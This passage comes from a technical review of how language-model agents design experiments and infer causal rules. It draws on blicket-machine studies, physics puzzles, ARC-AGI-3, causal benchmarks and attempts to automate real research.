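A model biased towards OR rules will generate them more often, but the procedure discards duplicates, so repetition gives a rule no extra weight. Each new explanation added to the list increases the agent's initial uncertainty.

In an invented example with three objects, the true rule is that B and C must be on the machine together, and the model proposes six explanations.

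| Test | Light | Explanations left |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | A alone; B alone; C alone; A or B; A and B; B and C |
| A with C | off | B alone; A and B; B and C |
| B | off | A and B; B and C |
| B with C | on | B and C |

The first test is good because three of the six explanations predict that the light will come on and the other three predict that it won't. After the third test, the agent has the right answer, which would also be the only explanation left on the full list of eleven.

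If the model had never proposed "B and C", the first two tests would have left "A and B" as the only explanation, and the agent might have stopped there with the wrong answer. The method therefore depends on which explanations the model proposes at the start. In the eight-object game, agents that began with more distinct explanations explored better and gave better answers. GPT-4o's tendency to explore less under OR than under AND also became much weaker. But in larger worlds, a complete list of explanations would be far too long to write out.

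In this method, the model still chooses the tests, but the question it has to answer is much clearer. It no longer has to keep track of the alternative hypotheses or remember to look for evidence against the leading one.

In *Doing experiments and revising rules with natural language and probabilistic reasoning* (2024), Piriyakulkij and colleagues also sampled explanations from a language model, in a world much like the blicket game. As Jhaveri and colleagues describe it, their method gives each explanation a probability, updates it as results come in, and selects tests by expected information gain. This requires more calculation than elimination but works better when the machine is unreliable. Suppose the explanations "A and B" and "B and C" are equally likely, and the machine works only 70% of the time when it should. If B and C together fail to light it once, elimination rules out "B and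 C" permanently, while updating the probabilities only lowers that explanation from 50% to 23%, and a later success with B and C would restore it.

### When the rule changes during the experiment

A list of explanations doesn't help if it leaves out the kind that is true. Alderete and colleagues created this situation with a blicket machine whose rule changes. At first, objects A and B together switch it on. After it has come on a set number of times, it needs C, D and E together instead, and the agent gets no signal that the rule has changed. The agent has 75 actions and may answer at any time.

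The researchers tested three versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The plain version had only the task description. The second also had a "context graph", a plan with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the evidence, and verify the conclusion. Each stage had a goal and guidelines, and the agent decided when to move on.

The third version added monitors, which the researchers call dynamic behaviours. From the tenth step, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the latest messages and a summary of the exploration so far. It rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly these suggested that a rule had stopped working after working for a while. If the score was 6 or more, the program added a stage to the plan, in which the agent would investigate a change of rule, and notified the agent.

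Each version played 50 games:

| Agent | Stopped before the change | Stopped just as it happened | Kept testing, right | Kept testing, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13 | 7 | 22 | 8 |
| With plan | 3 | 14 | 31 | 2 |
| With plan and monitors | 4 | 3 | 41 | 2 |

Agents that stopped before the rule changed counted as right, since the old rule still held. Those that stopped just as it changed were always wrong, because they had seen no evidence of the new rule.

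Alderete and colleagues focus on the games in which the agent kept testing. In those games, accuracy was 73.3% for the plain agent, 93.9% for the agent with a plan, and 95.3% for the agent with both a plan and monitors, so they credit the plan with 94% of the improvement in reasoning. However, they adopted this measure after seeing earlier results, and it excludes a different share of games for each version. Across all 50 games, the plain agent found the new rule in 44%, the agent with a plan in 62%, and the agent with both in 82%. By this count, the monitors contributed about as much as the plan.

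The plan seems to have improved the choice of tests. All eight plain agents that kept testing and failed named all five objects as blickets, so they had apparently noticed the change but couldn't isolate the three objects that mattered. The monitors mainly stopped agents from answering too soon.

The paper presents the monitors as a way for an agent to expand its own hypothesis space, though Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can only choose among expansions that someone has prepared. Here, the designers wrote the new stage in advance, and the message about it was a strong hint. Even without a monitor, the plain agent found the new rule in 22 of the 30 games in which it kept testing. The full system cost 30–50% more to run than the plain agent.

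The same system failed to help with two other surprises, although the designers had prepared monitors for them. When the right objects worked only 70% of the time, all three versions scored between 73% and 77%. The monitor detected the unreliability in 77% of these games, but the new stage gave the agent no method for weighing repeated results. When the order of the objects mattered, the full system succeeded in 30% of games and the plain agent in 20%, a difference that chance could explain.

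### Lessons from earlier experiments

In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) had the system write its own guidance, without changing the model's weights. Their method, HExA, runs an agent on a batch of practice puzzles. A language model then compares the successful and failed attempts and writes short lessons about strategies that work and common mistakes. The highest-rated lessons go into the agent's prompt for the next batch, and later attempts can refine or replace them.

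The researchers also built a set of physics puzzles called Interphyre. The agent chooses the size and position of a red ball, and a simulator shows what happens when it drops. The agent can inspect the scene, trace the effect of a trial placement and change the conditions before committing to an answer. In the catapult puzzle, the red ball has to hit one arm of a catapult so that a green ball flies to a target. A tiny change in the drop can send the green ball somewhere else, so knowing the laws of physics isn't enough to solve the puzzle.

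One printed run shows how the lessons guide an agent's experiments. The target was at position 3.50. Following a lesson about where to start, the agent dropped the ball from a height of −0.5, and the green ball landed too far away, at 4.78. It then tried a height of 0, and the green ball landed behind the catapult, at −0.92. The agent followed another lesson, which was to try the midpoint when the response jumps like this, because small steps are useless. From −0.25, the green ball landed at 3.29, close enough to solve the puzzle.

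On the two hardest puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed both the lessons and the chance to experiment:

| | Without lessons | With lessons |
|---|---|---|
| No experiments | 0% | 19% (45% with longer reasoning) |
| Experiments | 16% | 91% |

With the lessons in its prompt, the agent reached 90% even when its only feedback was whether each attempt had succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved from 6% to 100% on one of the two puzzles and from 0% to 76% on the other. The content of the lessons also mattered. On another puzzle, success was 50% with the right lessons, 12% with none, and 9% with lessons of similar length from a different puzzle.

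HExA comes closer to learning how to experiment than a designer's prompt does, because the agent draws the lessons from its own attempts. Some lessons, such as trying the midpoint, are real experimental methods, while others, such as the best place to drop the ball first, are more like partial answers. Chandra and colleagues partly separated these two kinds of lesson by giving the agent lessons from three easier puzzles, rewritten for the catapult without any practice on it. The agent succeeded on the catapult 44% of the time with these lessons, 11% with none, and 83% with lessons from the catapult itself. So about half of the gain carried over from other puzzles.

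HExA assumes that the agent can practise on many similar problems. In Interphyre, the simulator also reports whether each attempt succeeded, whereas an agent that names the wrong blickets gets no correction. HExA can work without scores for its attempts, but it solved fewer puzzles on every level where the researchers removed the scores.

An agent can also hit a target without understanding the mechanism. DiscoverPhysics is a more relevant test because the agent has to explain the laws of a simulated world. The lessons raised Claude Sonnet 5's explanation score, assigned by a language model, from 0.52 to 0.85 in one world and from 0.58 to 0.92 in another. But if the test cases obeyed the same laws as the practice cases, the lessons may already have contained much of the explanation.

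### Why statistical tools helped in one benchmark and not in another

Deb and colleagues found that agents did slightly worse at recovering the graph when given statistical tools. The tools were functions for correlation, for partial correlation (the correlation between two variables with others held fixed) and for testing independence. This is surprising because language models are poor at calculating from long tables of numbers.

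| Agent, with interventions allowed | Precision | Recall | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 with tools | 46.0% | 22.7% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 48.0% | 13.3% | 18.8% |

The tools made both models more cautious. The models ran more calculations, intervened less and submitted fewer arrows, and a larger share of those arrows were correct. This improved GPT-5.4's results by one measure, structural Hamming distance, which fell from 9.27 to 6.58.

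In Causal Discovery Bench, by contrast, statistical tools helped a lot. Liu and Peng report that agents with four simple statistical functions and the smallest budget found exactly the right causes more often than agents without tools did on a budget 125 times as large.

The most likely explanation is that the two benchmarks set different tasks. Liu and Peng's agents have to find the direct causes of one named outcome, with no hidden confounders. If the outcome doesn't affect any of the candidates, fitting one equation to enough observational data can identify those causes without experiments. Deb and colleagues' agents have to find the direction of every arrow in the causal graph. Correlations and independence tests often can't determine these directions, so the tools offered little help with what was already the models' main problem.

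The amount of data probably mattered too. Liu and Peng's agents could easily get more observations, while Deb and colleagues' agents had one fixed table with 15 to 50 rows. At the usual 5% threshold, an independence test detects a correlation only if it is above about 0.51 in a sample of 15 rows, or about 0.28 in a sample of 50. An agent that runs such tests on a small table will often find no correlation and may sensibly leave out the arrow.

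The tools did not lead to better experiments in either benchmark. Liu and Peng's agents averaged less than half a controlled experiment per episode, with or without tools, at every budget. They succeeded by analysing observations. The tools improved what agents did with the data they had, as did the consistency check that Yang and colleagues added to their crystal laboratory. A second set of tools, for checking causal structure, made no difference on the smallest or the largest budget. Liu and Peng attribute this to the agent not yet having reached a conclusion for the tools to check.

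Deb and colleagues' agents might have gained more from a function that compares each variable's average before and after an intervention. PC's greedy rule uses this calculation to direct arrows, and an agent can't use it without intervening first.

### Training the model

Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on "think in opposites" tests. The improvement lasted once the support was taken away, since the models then did better without the prompt, both in new number games and on the blicket machine. The largest gain in the number game came from training a small model on a larger model's prompted tests. The small model found almost three times as many rules as before, and its ratio more than doubled. Part of this gain must come from having a better teacher, because training on the larger model's ordinary tests also improved the small model.

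The researchers then looked for the same habit in mathematics. They gave the models hard competition problems, told them when an answer was wrong, and allowed up to five more attempts. The 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved 60% of one set of problems with the training and 33% without it, and 40% and 30% of a second set. The gains for the 32-billion-parameter model were small enough to be due to chance.

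Jhaveri and colleagues see this as evidence that the model had become better at abandoning a failed idea. However, the program flagged each wrong answer, whereas an experimenter with a mistaken theory has to discover that it is wrong. The mathematics test also compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so general practice at long, many-turn reasoning might explain some of the gain.

A different approach is to let a model try many tasks and learn from its own best attempts. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used ten kinds of task that require gathering information, including twenty questions, Battleship, Mastermind and a murder mystery. For most tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made 20 attempts, with its settings adjusted to produce variety. The researchers paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with one that had failed or taken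 much longer.

They first trained the model to copy the better attempts, then to prefer them to the worse ones. The second stage mainly reduces this quantity:

−log σ(β [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))])

Here w is the better attempt and l is the worse one. π is the probability the model gives to the actions in an attempt, π₀ is the probability a fixed reference copy of the model gives them, β is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the model makes the better attempt's actions more likely relative to the worse one's. It uses only the probabilities of the model's actions, not those of the replies it received.

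Average success across the ten kinds of task rose by 47% of its original value, and scores on standard tests of other abilities hardly changed. To see whether the skill was general, Tajwar and colleagues also trained models on nine kinds of task and tested them on the tenth. A model that had never trained on bandit tasks, where the goal is to find the best slot machine, improved its success rate on them from 42% to 62%, though this test used only one set-up. Models also improved on the other unfamiliar tasks the researchers report, though only minimally on Mastermind.

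This result is more encouraging than Li, Chang and Garcia's, in which the same Llama model learned two puzzles but then did no better than before on a third. Tajwar and colleagues trained their model on nine kinds of task rather than two, which may be enough to teach it something general. Their model also learned from its own successes, while Li, Chang and Garcia's learned to imitate a program's calculations. Nobody has tested these two differences separately.

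Tajwar and colleagues point out that the model has to succeed sometimes before training, or there are no good attempts to learn from. It can learn to prefer a clever test that it occasionally runs, but not one that it never tries. The training also rewards solving the task quickly, which favours informative questions only when guessing works less well. None of the ten tasks requires the model to produce a causal graph. The closest is a puzzle in which the model works out the hidden rule that turns one row of cells into the next.

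Tajwar and colleagues expect that full reinforcement learning, where the model keeps generating new attempts as it improves, would work even better. But it needs more practice than written lessons do, at least at first. Chandra and colleagues compared the two on a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, using two of the easier Interphyre puzzles. After the same amount of practice, the success rates were 23% and 12% with lessons, and 20% and 6% with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning caught up after 3.2 times as much practice on the first puzzle and 1.5 times as much on the second. The retrained model also needed no lessons in its prompt.

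## How far do these results carry to newer models and to real research?

Most of the evidence on causal discovery comes from models that are no longer among the best. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

| Study | Task | Models include |
|---|---|---|
| GX-Chen and colleagues | Blicket machine | GPT-4o, deepseek-reasoner, o4-mini |
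| Samiei and colleagues | Blicket machine | gpt-5, deepseek-reasoner |
| Jhaveri and colleagues | Number rules, blickets | GPT-4o, Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | Categories | GPT-5.2-Chat, Llama 4 Maverick |
| Yang and colleagues | Crystal laboratory | GPT-5.2-high, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3.5 |
| Deb and colleagues | Whole causal graphs | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| CausalGame | Drone design | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 |
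| Causal Discovery Bench | Direct causes of an outcome | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| ACED | Faulty production systems | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 |

None of the models listed is one of the three current leaders, so readers have to infer from other tests how those three would do on causal tasks. The closest listed model is GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026.

### Games without instructions

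The newest models have taken one relevant test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 turn-based games in which the player has to try the controls, work out how the game behaves, discover the goal and reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring at the launch in March 2026. For each level an agent finishes, it earns

score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1

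where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. An agent that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

Squaring makes low scores understate how well an agent played. An agent that finished every level but took 3.6 times as many actions as the person would score about 7.8%, the same score OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got in July. A rising score can therefore mean that a model solves more levels, uses fewer actions per level, or both.

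The table follows one company's models through 2026. The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

| Model | Released or tested | Official set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.26% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | spring | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In the official ARC-AGI-3 set-up, a model loses its reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes it chose to write. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI reran its model with the reasoning preserved and older material summarised, which multiplied the score by five. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the newer model's scores in both set-ups. Scores rose steeply between the two models in each set-up. However, the older model's 7.8% comes from the official set-up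 and the newer model's 99.9% from the one that preserves reasoning, so the gap between them reflects the change in set-up as well as the better model.

By late November, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, a version of Gemini 4 at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. It also listed GPT-6 at 99.95%, so these scores probably come from set-ups that preserve reasoning.

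With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra also took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median includes only people who finished the level, from a pool of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even once they could solve the games.

This is strong evidence that the best models of late 2026 can explore an unfamiliar world efficiently, which GPT-4o couldn't do reliably on an eight-object blicket machine. It is weaker evidence that they can discover causal structure. As ARC Prize points out, the games are closed-ended and deterministic, so players have no noise to average out. Players also find out when they have completed a level, and can finish without stating how the game works.

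When GPT-6 Astra could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with patrolling guards, one of these programs compared predictions with observations. Failed runs in the crystal laboratory often ended with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own data, and a program like this would have caught the mistake.

### Is there a trend on causal tasks?

On the simpler causal tasks, newer models score close to the maximum. On AND machines, gpt-5 found the blickets and the rule in 92% of games, while deepseek-chat did so in 4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro always recovered graphs of ten molecules that GPT-4o usually failed to recover. Each comparison uses the same task and rules for both models, but the models come from different companies, so it doesn't measure how much any one line of models has improved.

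The trend is less clear where evidence is noisy, misleading or hard to act on. In CausalGame, Claude Opus 4.7 did not clearly improve on Opus 4.5. In ACED, GPT-6 Astra only matched a simple correlation procedure. It also solved just 6% and 0% of trials on the two hardest Interphyre puzzles without lessons from earlier attempts.

*Unsatz* (2026) is a newer comparison of nine agents on 80 worlds from 20 domains. The agents have to make discoveries without an "ansatz", an assumed form for the answer. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 worlds, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and no other agent solved more than 24. GPT-6 Astra solved 12 worlds that Fable didn't, and Fable solved two that GPT-6 Astra didn't, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Together these two agents solved 50 worlds, and the other seven solved only four that neither of them had.

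DeepSeek and Kimi used 90% of their budgets on average, close to GPT-6 Astra's 93%, but solved about a third as many worlds, so budget use did not explain Astra's lead. The leading agents had saturated ARC-AGI-3 but not this test, in which 26 of the 80 worlds were not solved by any agent.

### Why the scores don't line up

GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right causes in all 15 worlds of one comparison in Causal Discovery Bench, solved 60% of the worlds in *Unsatz*, and fixed 53% of the systems in ACED. On ARC-AGI-3 it scored either 62.7% or 99.9%. The model hardly changed between these tests, but the definition of success did. Success meant a complete list of causes in Causal Discovery Bench, a solved world in *Unsatz*, a repair that achieved most of the possible gain in ACED, and a level finished in few actions in ARC-AGI-3.

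The scores expected from random guessing also differ. Randomly drawn graphs score an edge F1 of about 24% in Deb and colleagues' worlds, and random repairs work 13% of the time in ACED. A score of 30% would therefore be close to guessing in the first test but more than twice the random rate in the second.

Memory may matter as much in ACED as it did in ARC-AGI-3, because ACED's agents, like players in the official ARC-AGI-3 set-up, depend largely on their own notes. GPT-6 Astra might do considerably better in ACED with its reasoning preserved, but we can't infer the size of that gain from the gain in ARC-AGI-3.

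Small samples add more uncertainty. An agent with a true success rate of 82% would still solve all 15 worlds in a 15-world test about one time in twenty. In *Unsatz*, a second attempt by GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1 had the same outcome as the first on only 78% of worlds. Several of the causal studies ran each world once, so a gap of a few worlds between two models may disappear on a second run.

A score may also depend on things other than how well an agent experiments. Lorup (2026) argues in *Openhagen Worlds* that most discovery benchmarks can't separate skill at choosing informative experiments from the effects of recall, unstated scoring rules and shortcuts. In the same work, training raised a small model's success rate on familiar kinds of world from 9.0% to 14.8%, but part of the gain came from formatting commands correctly.

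### What meaningful names add

Evaluators often give variables random names so that a model can't recite the answer, but this also removes knowledge that a scientist would use. Suppose one gene in 5,000 causes a disease, and each is equally likely to be the cause. Finding it requires 12.3 bits of information. A biologist who can narrow the list to five genes needs only 2.3 more bits, so background knowledge has replaced about ten error-free experiments that each halve the list. If the causal gene isn't among the five, though, no experiment on those five will identify it.

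In *BoxingGym*, Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how knowing the subject of an experiment affects language models' performance. They built ten simulated worlds from published scientific models, including the growth of dugongs, the spread of a disease and people's choices between money now and more money later. Each agent ran up to ten experiments and then predicted new outcomes. It was told the subject in one condition and given only an abstract description, such as "you receive a tuple of three values", in the other.

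The researchers scored predictions as

(agent's error − error of always predicting the average) ÷ a measure of the normal spread

so zero means that the agent did no better than someone who always predicts the average, and a negative score is better. After ten experiments, models often predicted better when they had not been told the subject. Sometimes a model that knew it made too strong an assumption, for example that a signal fades symmetrically around the centre of the map, and kept the assumption as results came in. In the money task, GPT-4o's error grew with more experiments.

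Knowing the subject should have helped, since the worlds followed established scientific models, but the language models apparently went wrong by adding specific assumptions of their own and failing to revise them. The Claude agents that analysed gene data had a similar problem, since they followed reversed evidence much more often when the gene names were hidden. By contrast, Havrilla and colleagues' method did well with real variable names, on graphs that mostly agreed with what people had already written. Names seem to help when the model's beliefs are right and hurt when the data contradict them, and a test with random names leaves out both effects.

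Gandhi and colleagues also measured the quality of the experiments directly, by comparing the expected information gain of the agent's choice with that of the best of 100 random experiments. Of the six models, GPT-4o chose the most informative experiments. Qwen-32B chose less informative ones but predicted well in some worlds, so here too good predictions did not guarantee good experiments. All six models date from early 2025 or earlier, and each ran only five trials per world. In two of the worlds, a language model plays the human participants. *Model Discovery Agent* leaves these two out because they mainly reveal that model's own preferences.

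An older test, *DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024), let agents walk around a simulated colony, pick up instruments and investigate problems such as an illness among the colonists. Its 120 tasks cover eight topics at three levels of difficulty. The worlds are simplified but realistic, so common sense and scientific knowledge apply.

| | Normal tasks completed | Challenge tasks completed |
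|---|---|---|
| Best GPT-4o agent | 18% | 18% |
| Human scientists | 76% | 56% |

The eleven scientists had at least a master's degree in a natural science. Each played only one version of a task, while the agents' scores are averages over five versions. The agents also had trouble with ordinary actions. The best agent passed a test of moving through doors only 20% of the time, so poor scientific reasoning can't explain all of its failures.

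This agent's success at a task didn't always match its ability to explain it. In one set of plant-growing tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time but never stated the rule that governed the plants' growth. In the reactor tasks, which resemble the later crystal laboratory, it sometimes stated part of the right relationship but never got the reactors running. Jansen and colleagues didn't run a version with the names removed, so their results can't show how much background knowledge contributed.

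### Proofs come with a checker

AI systems solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026, but this doesn't show that a simple causal puzzle is easy for them, because experimenters have no equivalent of a proof checker. A proof checker accepts correct formal proofs and rejects faulty ones, with little computation and as often as necessary. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and the checker will identify it.

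An experimenter can't filter 500 theories that way. Several may fit every result so far, as with the two wirings of the light panel, and only a new experiment can tell them apart. That experiment may cost money, give a noisy result or measure the wrong thing. The experimenter also has to decide when there is enough evidence, whereas an accepted proof needs no more.

Mathematical skill still helps with some of an experimenter's work. It should reduce the algebra mistakes that GPT-5-mini seems to have made in the crystal laboratory, and it helps an agent work out which explanations a result rules out. But training a model in mathematics doesn't automatically make it a good experimenter. In Gandhi and colleagues' tests, OpenThinker models, which had extra training on maths and code, did worse than general-purpose Qwen models. In July 2026, Alberto contrasted GPT-5.6's ability to work on Erdős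 problems, a collection of mathematical questions, with its 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Scores on those games later rose much higher, so the gap was temporary, but this isn't evidence that better mathematics closed it.

### Research without an answer key

Unlike these tests, real research comes with no checker and no list of candidate causes. Researchers also have to choose a worthwhile question. An experiment may take weeks, and a broken instrument can produce results that look like a discovery.

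The research group Epoch AI tried to hand some of its work to six models. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. The models suggested promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

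In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models but allowed them too little text to finish. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when they were an effect of its own set-up. A simple controlled experiment, rerunning the failed cases with a larger allowance, would have shown whether the limit caused the failures.

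Newer models still have this problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, including these two, which are two of the strongest current models. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. This resembles the early commitment that researchers saw in toy worlds. However, the tasks cover much more than experimenting, so the results can't be read as scores for causal discovery.

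*TruthInsightBench* (2026) points to a similar weakness in work closer to laboratory science. It tested four coding-agent programs, all using the same model, on 40 open-ended tasks from ten scientific fields. The agents carried out analyses well but showed weak scientific judgement. Their total scores were statistically indistinguishable, so none of the programs made up for the model's weakness.

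Research agents are nevertheless improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. An agent can do all three without deciding which hypothesis to test, so these rates could rise quickly without any improvement in that ability.
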